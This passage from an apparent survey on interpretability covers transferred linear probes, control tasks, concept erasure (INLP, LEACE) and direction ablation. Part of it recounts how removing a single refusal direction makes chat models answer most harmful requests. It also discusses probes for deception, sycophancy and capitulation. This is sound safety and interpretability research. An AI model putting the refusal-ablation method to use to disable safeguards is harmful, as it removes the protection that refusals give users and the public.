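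On short chat messages, the correctly trained models did worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58 (an AUC of about 0.34). A refitted probe still separated the same messages about as well as in the base model (d′ of 1.32 against 1.42). The cues that mark AI news tend to indicate the opposite in chat messages. A probe for AI news, fitted on the base model, ranked the messages in a similar order to the fine-tuned models' answers, with a correlation of 0.68. For models trained on random answers, the correlation was 0.04. Fine-tuning had connected the answer to a signal already in the base model, and that signal was wrong for chats.

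Late layers can also depend on changes in the early ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests what a fine-tuned model's late layers do when they receive activations from the base model's early layers. In several instruction-following models, the effect of the new late layers depended heavily on the model's own early computation. This dependence was close to zero in models that had only been trained further on code or biomedical text. Finding a change in the layers after the probe therefore doesn't prove that the layers before the probe are irrelevant.

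### Probes that detect wording or topic

A probe may be accurate in both models because it detects something that merely correlates with harm, such as words, topic or format. These are part of the input, and every successor model processes the same input, so a probe that relies on them should transfer well whether or not the new model still responds to harm.

AUC cannot show whether a probe's score also depends on something other than its target, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises it. One probe scores each review as T and another as T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the others. Both probes have an AUC of 1 because they rank every review that praises the service above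 every review that criticises it, but only the second probe's score changes when the review's opinion of the food changes.

Klein then measured the effect in two language models, using training reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between the two service classes, depending on the probe, although the probes had statistically equivalent AUCs. In Gemma-2-9B, the range was 25 to 63 percent. The training sample mattered more than any natural link between the attributes. First-person writing is equally common in good and bad product reviews, but probes still relied on it when Klein's sample paired it with bad ones.

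When the training data paired the attributes evenly, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, although some remained in the restaurant reviews. Klein also chose probes by their AUC on reviews where the two opinions conflict. This reduced the food effect in Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered ordinary AUC by about 0.012.

Safety probes can have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of several chat models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers were at least 98 percent accurate, but one that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent too. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The activation classifiers still flagged 63 to 92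 percent of these as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of the harmless prompts.

These malicious and ordinary prompts came from different datasets, so the difference in style was easy to learn. By contrast, the probes that Tsatsos tested on XSTest clearly beat a text classifier. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about how people build training sets, and does not apply equally to every harm probe.

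Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probe in Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but the examples of each type came from a different benchmark. After they removed everything predictable from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance for three classes.

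That drop cannot show whether the probe detected reasoning or only the benchmark, because benchmark and reasoning type coincided perfectly, so removing one also removed the other. Steering gave independent but weak evidence. Pushing activations from one type towards another restored 40.0 percent of answers, against 31.7 percent for random directions of equal size, a difference that chance could easily produce.

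### What control tasks rule out

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself, because a flexible classifier with enough examples can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

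Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model, since that probe could have memorised nearly all the tags.

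In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is an unnatural comparison. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best control classifier simply memorises each word's tag.

A transferred probe cannot memorise the target model's activations, because its weights are frozen. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a related point about difference-of-means directions applied to new data without retraining. Because the probe's flexibility is not the main concern in that setting, the paper compares the direction with random directions as well as with directions from shuffled labels.

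None of these controls catches a probe that detects wording. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the wording, so the probe fails on the shuffled labels and its selectivity looks excellent.

### Directions that mix active and inactive parts

A probed direction can also contain several components, only some of which affect the output. The harm direction in the earlier two-dimensional example gave a large weight to length. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a trained probe gave weight to features other than the probed concept even in a set-up designed to favour a pure direction.

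Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into such components. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions, called features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, then

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and so w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features at layer 20 by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer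 than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing an equally small group that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones (a relative change of 0.24 against 0.05).

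Deleting the whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so it did affect the output. Nearly all the flips from removing shared features went from "True" to "False", so these features control a leaning towards "True". Removing them did not make the model honest, since its accuracy under an instruction to deceive fell from 40 to 33 percent.

The two groups are less distinct than these figures suggest. In a test that ranked features on half the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared group flipped 12.2 percent of answers and removing the probe-only group flipped 8.5 percent. Alignment also doesn't account for how active a feature is. When the researchers selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction. Much of what the probe measured in this model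 was therefore connected to the output.

A mixed direction could also keep a transferred probe accurate. If fine-tuning made the later layers ignore the shared features, the remaining features could still separate the probe's scores for the different classes. Tiwari and colleagues studied one model at one layer, so their experiment did not test this possibility.

The method also works only when the sparse features capture what the probe measures. For a probe that detects cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, the features preserved 26 percent of the probe's margin between its classes. Removing them barely changed the original probe's predictions, and Tiwari and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from that case.

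## How does amnesic probing test whether a model uses a property?

Amnesic probing deletes directions from a layer's activations until no linear probe can recover the property. The experimenter then runs the rest of the model on the edited activations and measures how its output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

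### Erasing a property in rounds

The erasing procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Collect activations from one layer, each with a label for the property.
2. Train a linear probe on them and scale its weight vector to length one. Call the result ŵ.
3. Multiply every activation h by the matrix P = I − ŵŵᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the component along ŵ, because Ph = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ.
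4. Train a new probe on the projected activations, project out its direction too, and repeat.
5. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest class. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that.
6. Run the model, apply all the projections at that layer, and let the rest of the model work with the cleaned activations.

A probe for a property with many classes has one weight vector per class, so each round can remove dozens of directions.

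The earlier two-dimensional example shows why one round of projection is not enough. Harmful requests averaged (2, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), where the first coordinate tracked harm and the second length. The logistic probe pointed along (1, −0.8), so ŵ = (0.78, −0.62), and P has the rows (0.39, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.61). A harmful request with activation (2, 1) becomes (1.27, 1.59). After the projection, the old probe gives every request the same score. But the harmful average moves to (0.78, 0.98) while the harmless average stays at (0, 0), so a refitted probe can still partly separate the two classes, with an AUC of 0.75, down from 0.99.

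A second round removes the remaining direction. Because there are only two dimensions, every activation becomes (0, 0), which erases the information about length along with the information about harm. The first round had already raised this request's length coordinate from 1 to 1.59. A real layer has many more dimensions and keeps more information, but INLP can damage it in the same way.

### Two controls

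Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with a matched random control and counted a property as used only if erasing it reduced performance more than the control did. The gap can be very large. When Jiang applied INLP to two small pretrained models, erasure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 0.03.

For the other control, they restored the property by attaching a short vector that encoded the correct label to each cleaned activation and retraining the layers after it. If performance returns, the missing label can explain the damage; otherwise, the erasure must have removed something else as well.

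This control is imperfect because retraining changes the model being tested, and because attaching the labels improved BERT's predictions by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased. It would be weaker for a harm probe, because whether a request is harmful almost determines whether the model should refuse it. A retrained output layer could therefore learn to refuse from the label alone, regardless of what the erasure had removed.

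### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's 768-dimensional last layer and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94 percent.

| Property (number of classes) | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
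|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, such as subject (41) | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type (19) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

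Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read at this layer but the output doesn't need. Probes found them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, and erasing them didn't reduce word accuracy. Erasing parts of speech or entity types reduced word accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions did. The evidence that the model uses grammatical roles is weak, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 reduced word accuracy almost as much as erasing the roles did. Restoring the erased label brought word accuracy back to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical role, where it reached 74 percent.

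Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the loss from erasure (a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. With only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation, and raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since guessing already scores 86 percent. Subtracting the guessing rate from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss to 0.77. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports the original conclusion with a different kind of removal. It switched off the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for a property, and again probe accuracy did not reflect how much the model's predictions worsened.

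In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, BERT predicted hidden words with 57 percent accuracy. Erasing the coarse part of speech reduced this to 33 percent, while erasing random directions reduced it to 55 percent. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". This is a plausible effect of losing the part of speech, which would otherwise narrow the choice to a few conjunctions.

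### Correlated properties

INLP removes whatever its probes rely on, which may include more than the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* with classifiers that could not be using the property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained it only on examples where this property had a single value, so it had no reason to rely on the property. Erasing only the property should therefore not have changed the classifier's accuracy.

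Instead, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. The accuracy of similar classifiers for tweets fell below 60 percent. Amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the property. The random control would not reveal the mistake, because removing random directions rarely affects the features that the classifier needs.

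One remedy is to fit the erasure on balanced data, in which the property and the correct answer are unrelated. With balanced data, the contradiction classifier did not collapse. Another is to measure what else the erasure changes. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate validation probes on balanced data that the intervention had not used, then checked whether the targeted property was gone (completeness) and the others were unchanged (selectivity). In BERT, no method did well on both at every layer, and removal methods, including INLP, were far less reliable than methods that replace a property's value.

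### Erasing with the smallest change

INLP often removes far more directions than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that removing one direction, the difference between the class means, keeps linear probes from recovering a property about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the remaining information less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. They prove that linear classifiers trained with a standard convex loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Making the class means equal is therefore enough to erase a property. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

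For two classes it takes a simple form. Let δ be the difference between the class means, m the overall mean, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Then

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·δ)] δ.

The bracket measures how far x lies along w, the logistic direction in the earlier example. The formula then subtracts that amount along δ, the difference between the means.

In the example, δ = (2, 0), w points along (1, −0.8), and m = (1, 0) if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. The formula becomes r(x) = (1 + 0.8x₂, x₂), which moves the request at (2, 1) to (1.8, 1). Its length coordinate doesn't change, and its harm coordinate becomes the value predicted from length alone. Both classes now average (1, 0). The mean squared change per request is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting the harm coordinate to its average and 3 for setting both coordinates to their averages.

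LEACE can still change properties correlated with the one it erases. If harmful requests in the fitting data were longer than harmless ones, δ would point partly along length, and the erasure would change the model's representation of length too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. If three positive examples score 0, 0 and 3 and three negative ones all score 1, both classes average 1, but the AUC is 0.33.

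*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The figures are word accuracy, which started at 94.1 percent.

| Property | INLP: erasure | INLP: random control | LEACE: erasure | LEACE: random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
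| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP needed 779, 765 and 240 projections to erase the three properties, and for the first two, the random control did more damage than the erasure. LEACE needed only 41, 45 and 12, and its erasure did more damage than the random control for all three. The loss attributable to these properties was 21 to 85 points with INLP but 4 to 23 with LEACE. BERT does use all three properties at its last layer, but most of the damage in the original experiment probably came from the erasure method. This comparison is based on a single run on one small model.

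The erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. But INLP reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions they occupy) by 360 and LEACE by 17, so INLP's peak at layer 6 is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

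### What survives a linear erasure

Both methods remove only what a linear probe can recover. Suppose one coordinate is +2 or −2 for harmful requests and +0.5 or −0.5 for harmless ones, with both signs equally common. Both classes average zero, so LEACE changes nothing and a linear probe fails. But the coordinate's absolute value separates the classes perfectly, and a later layer can compute it with two ordinary neurons. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example where a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues found that LEACE could leave information in a vision model that a quadratic classifier recovered.

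Later layers can also restore what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasure in the upper half. The later layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces or collected it again from neighbouring words.

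Belrose and colleagues deal with this by erasing the property at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit each layer's erasure on activations that the erasures at earlier layers have already changed, because an erasure fitted on the intact model might miss what the altered layers produce. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

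Nonlinear erasure would be more thorough, but it is harder to use in a running model. *MANCE* (2026) notes that the output of one such method, Obliviator, may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case the next layer cannot accept it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier while keeping the other information intact.

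If a model performs worse after linear erasure of a property, that is evidence that the model uses the property, provided that the controls hold. If performance doesn't drop, the model may not use the property, may use a nonlinear version of it, or may rebuild it after the erasure.

### The source's erasure or the target's own

To test whether a target model still uses what a transferred probe detects, an experimenter can erase the property in two ways. The first is to fit the erasure on the source and apply it unchanged to the target, as with the probe. This tests whether the target's output depends on the directions that carried the property in the source. The second is to fit a new erasure on the target's activations, which tests whether the target uses the property in any linearly readable form at that layer. Only the new erasure can support a conclusion about the property as a whole,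 because the one fitted on the source may not remove all of the property from the target.

An erasure can be incomplete even when the transferred probe has lost no accuracy. In the example, suppose fine-tuning moves the average harmful request from (2, 0) to (2.8, 1), while the average harmless request stays at (0, 0) and the spread doesn't change. The old probe, (1, −0.8), gives the new harmful average a score of 2.8 − 0.8 = 2, the same as before, so its AUC stays at 0.99.

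Applying the source's LEACE formula, r(x) = (1 + 0.8x₂, x₂), moves the harmful average to (1.8, 1) and the harmless average to (1, 0). The transferred probe then gives every request the same score, so the erasure looks complete. But a refitted probe still separates the classes with an AUC of 0.76, because harmful and harmless requests in the target also differ on the length coordinate. For a two-class property, a LEACE formula from the source works fully in the target only if the difference between the class means lies along the same line in both models.

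*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that after a single projection removes a direction v, a unit-length direction u keeps a squared length of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the cosine of the angle between u and v. In distilled Llama, the safety direction had turned by 35.1 degrees, so ρ is 0.82 and 57 percent of the new direction's length would survive removal of the old one. If the classes were round clouds, a refitted probe would still have an AUC of about 0.80. INLP removes many more directions, so it is more likely to remove the rotated one, but it also does more unrelated damage.

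Choosing a layer involves a similar trade-off. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in 15 models. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 standard training runs, which suggests that the source model's erasure fits the target better at early layers. But erasing early gives later layers more opportunity to rebuild the property. Billa's measures also ignore pure rotations, which are enough to make an old erasure miss the property.

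### Comparing the cost in two models

Each erasure needs a refitted probe that performs at chance and a control that removes a random subspace of the same size. The prompts, layer and token position must also be the same for both models.

The models may also start with different refusal gaps, so the effect of erasure is best compared as a share of each model's original gap. Suppose the source refuses 80 percentage points more of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. This gap falls to 20 points after the source's own erasure and to 76 after random removal. Erasure has therefore reduced the gap by 56 points more than the control did, or 70 percent of the original gap. In the target, the gap starts at 60 points and falls to 45 after its own erasure and to 57 after random removal. The extra reduction is 12 points, or 20 percent. The target's refusals would then depend much less than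 the source's on linearly readable harm information at that layer, even if both probes had the same AUC.

Belrose and colleagues used a comparable design on models of different sizes, with a separate erasure and random control for each. Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error of Pythia-1.4B from 0.70 to 2.25 bits per byte and that of Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, while the random control added 0.02 in both. The increase beyond the control was nearly twice as large in the bigger model.

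Running both erasures in the target gives four possible results, assuming that the target's own erasure leaves no linear trace:

| Extra cost of the source's erasure | Extra cost of the target's own erasure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large | large | the target uses the property, at least partly through the source's directions |
| none | large | the target uses the property through directions that the source's erasure missed |
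| none | none | no sign of use at this layer, though nonlinear or rebuilt information may remain |
| large | none | the source's erasure probably damages something else in the target |

### Before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have applied a source model's erasure to its fine-tuned successor. The closest, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), ran amnesic probing on a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) with and without an extra round of fine-tuning, but fitted a new INLP erasure for each version.

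The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one noun. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". By design, the answer depends on two features, how the nouns are related and whether the context reverses the inference, as "not" does.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this task from 57 to 80 percent. A probe for the relation between the nouns scored 80 percent both before and after, so its accuracy did not reflect the improvement. Erasure did not reflect it either. Removing the noun relation changed the fine-tuned model's task accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and removing both features changed it by 0.3 points. In the original model, erasing the noun relation raised task accuracy by 9 points.

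Rozanova and colleagues conclude that the test failed, although its results, taken at face value, would mean that the fine-tuned model uses neither of the features that determine the answer. They had also erased the correct answer, which reduced probe accuracy from 78 to 41 percent but task accuracy by only 1.6 points. The model's output layer is a classifier for that answer and was still right 78 percent of the time, so the information must have survived the erasure.

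They suspect that INLP removed too few directions from a highly redundant representation, because it removes only a few per round for properties with two or three classes. Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so the random control could not reveal the problem. They therefore tried the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing, and kept only the directions that the probes find. As they kept more directions, accuracy rose faster with those for the noun relation than with random ones, but the directions for the context had no clear advantage.

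## What does removing only the probed direction show?

Direction ablation subtracts an activation's component along one direction and lets the model continue from what is left:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probed direction scaled to length one. This is the first round of INLP without the later rounds, so it needs no further training and disturbs the model much less. But it also removes much less, which complicates the reading of both a small effect and a large one.

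### How it became the common test

The method spread after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used it to switch off refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They subtracted the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones, at each layer and at each token that closes the user's turn. They kept the resulting direction that, on a validation set, best stopped refusals when removed and triggered them when added, while changing little else. They then removed this direction at every layer and token position.

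An equivalent edit makes the removal permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ŵŵᵀW, so no layer can write along ŵ. On 159 harmful requests, this raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7 to 79 percent. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from 0 to 23 percent with the model's default system prompt and reached 80 percent without it. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

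Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for its effect on behaviour, whereas people usually choose a probed direction because it classifies well. The refusal direction is also not unique. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different types of refusal have distinct directions, but ablating a single direction built from a mixture of 11 types suppresses refusal broadly.

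### A refitted probe usually recovers

Jiang tested whether ablating a probe's direction removes the property. The experiments used small four-layer networks with 128 dimensions, trained on three tasks:

- parity, where the network tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd
- permutation, where it tracks the running result of reordering three objects, which has six possible states
- bracket depth, where it tracks how many brackets are open.

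The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Four training runs for each task and architecture gave 60 networks.

Jiang fitted a logistic probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to the result. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions that a multiclass probe uses.

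As in the earlier two-copy example, h = (y, y), ablation can then either ruin the output or leave it unchanged, depending on which copy the later layers use. Jiang found both patterns. Deleting one direction cost the bracket transformer close to a third of its task accuracy, while on parity and permutation the loss was between 0 and 4.9 percent. (An appendix lists larger parity losses, of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, so those near-zero figures are less secure than the refitting result.)

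Whether a refitted probe can still recover the property depends on how the removed direction was found. In the earlier harm-and-length example, a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.75 after the logistic direction was removed, but only 0.5 after the difference between the means was removed, because only length remained. Jiang's result is therefore a warning about directions taken from probe weights. By LEACE's theorem, a difference-of-means direction for a two-class property should pass the refit check, at least at the layer and position where the experimenter computed it.

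### Erasing the whole subspace

Jiang then ran INLP on the same networks and measured the damage as a relative drop:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance).

Dividing the drop in accuracy by the gap between the original accuracy and chance makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy from 98 to 74 percent. On parity, where chance is 50 percent, the relative drop is 24/48 = 0.50. On bracket depth, which has 11 classes and a chance level of 9.1 percent, it is 24/88.9 = 0.27.

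The table gives the relative drop from erasing the probe's subspace, with the drop from a random subspace of the same size in brackets.

| Network | Parity | Permutation | Bracket depth (32 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
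| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

In nine of the ten parity and permutation cells, erasure reduced performance by 0.78 to 0.98, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.039. Removing only one direction would have suggested that these networks hardly use the property. The bracket column stops at 32 directions because full erasure there reached Jiang's limit of 100 out of 128, and removing 100 random directions reduced performance by up to 0.64.

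The exception is Mamba on parity, where the four runs differed widely. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514, about chance, and the network still solved the task perfectly. Parity had presumably reached the output in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. The LSTM on parity showed the opposite pattern, losing nearly all its accuracy although a refitted probe still scored 0.859. The drop shows that the network needed the deleted directions, but erasure had hit the limit there too and left parity largely readable.

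Erasure was usually incomplete in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768 dimensions, and removed up to 256 directions. Refitted probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, they still scored 0.54 and 0.64 on average, so Jiang treats the earlier drops of 0.71 and 0.89 as lower bounds. On brackets, removing 256 random directions lowered Pythia's score by 0.42, so less of the drop there can be attributed to removing the property.

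### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Researchers often test the layer where the probe works best. On the bracket task, ablating one direction had its largest effect at a different layer. Layers are numbered from 0, and losses are relative drops in percent.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss from ablation there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
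| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

The probes were about 99 percent accurate at the best layers. The largest losses had standard deviations of 19 to 23 points across training runs, so it is clearer that the layers differ than by how much. On parity and permutation, the Pythia-160M layer that the probe read most accurately also had the largest loss, but that loss was under 4 percent.

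A second problem comes from how people fit probes. They often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, then divide the fitted weights by the same numbers to return to the original coordinates. This gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. Ablating a direction along which activations barely vary has little effect, regardless of what the model uses. For Mamba-130M on parity, activations varied no more along the probed direction than along a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the variance along the direction is less than three times that along a random one. For a transferred direction, this check has to use the target model's activations, because fine-tuning may have changed how much they vary along it.

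### Directions that detect and steer but don't suppress

Similar gaps appear in chat models. In April 2026 an independent researcher published a small set of experiments on refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The researcher tested whether directions separated the classes, whether subtracting a multiple of them reduced the behaviour, and whether projecting them out did. The researcher proposed the third test as a "necessity check", because a large enough push along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

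Steering worked in every case, and nearly all the directions classified well, with AUCs of at least 0.91 on held-out data. The results of projection depended on the model and on how the direction had been found:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | suppressed | suppressed |
| Gemma-2, refusal | rose by 3 points | suppressed |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | suppressed | no effect |
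| Mistral-7B, refusal | not suppressed (AUC 0.49) | not suppressed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The researcher attributes this result to a confound. If the harmful examples are also longer or more formal than the harmless ones, the difference of means combines a signal the model uses with one it does not use. When the unused signal makes up most of that difference, ablation mostly removes that signal and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

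A calculation shows when this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate drives refusal and the second tracks length. In the examples used to find the direction, harmful requests average (1, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), so ŵ = (0.32, 0.95). A harmful request at (1, 0), which isn't unusually long, becomes (0.9, −0.3) after ablation and keeps 90 percent of its refusal signal, but one at (1, 3) becomes (0, 0) and loses all of it. The refusal signal therefore survives only in harmful requests whose length differs from the average of the harmful examples. If the test requests closely resemble those examples, the confound alone doesn't explain a null result.

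To correct for the confound, the researcher removed the main direction of variation within the classes before computing the difference of means. On Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the old one, and ablating it lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas ablating the old one had raised them by 3. On Llama-3 sycophancy, the cosine was 1.00, so there was nothing to correct. Logistic regression must have failed there for another reason, perhaps because it turns away from the difference of means to cancel correlated noise.

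The researcher also proposed using a cosine threshold of 0.80 to choose between the two versions. This rule sorted all 22 tested cases correctly, but the threshold was derived from those same cases. The study is by one person and covers two behaviours. Its most useful result is that a good AUC and successful steering didn't predict the effect of ablation.

A preregistered experiment offers some evidence for a link between a direction's accuracy and the effect of removing it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked chat models trivia questions, objected to the correct answers and recorded whether the models switched to wrong ones. They took the difference between the average activations when models switched and when they held firm, comparing responses to the same question so that question difficulty couldn't explain the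 difference.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction had an AUC of 0.778, and ablating it reduced switching from a baseline of 17.8 percent by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.710 and switching rose by 1.4 points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC was 0.632 and switching fell by 2.1 points. Neither of the last two changes was distinguishable from zero.

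Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of the probe predicts its causal relevance. Three models is a small sample for this claim, and the interval for the smallest model, from −5.9 to +2.1, includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not compare removing the probed direction with removing random directions in the same model. The ablation software made Llama repeat itself in 13 percent of its replies, whether or not a direction was ablated.

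### Later layers can compensate

Ablation can also have little effect because the rest of the network compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation on ordinary text for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

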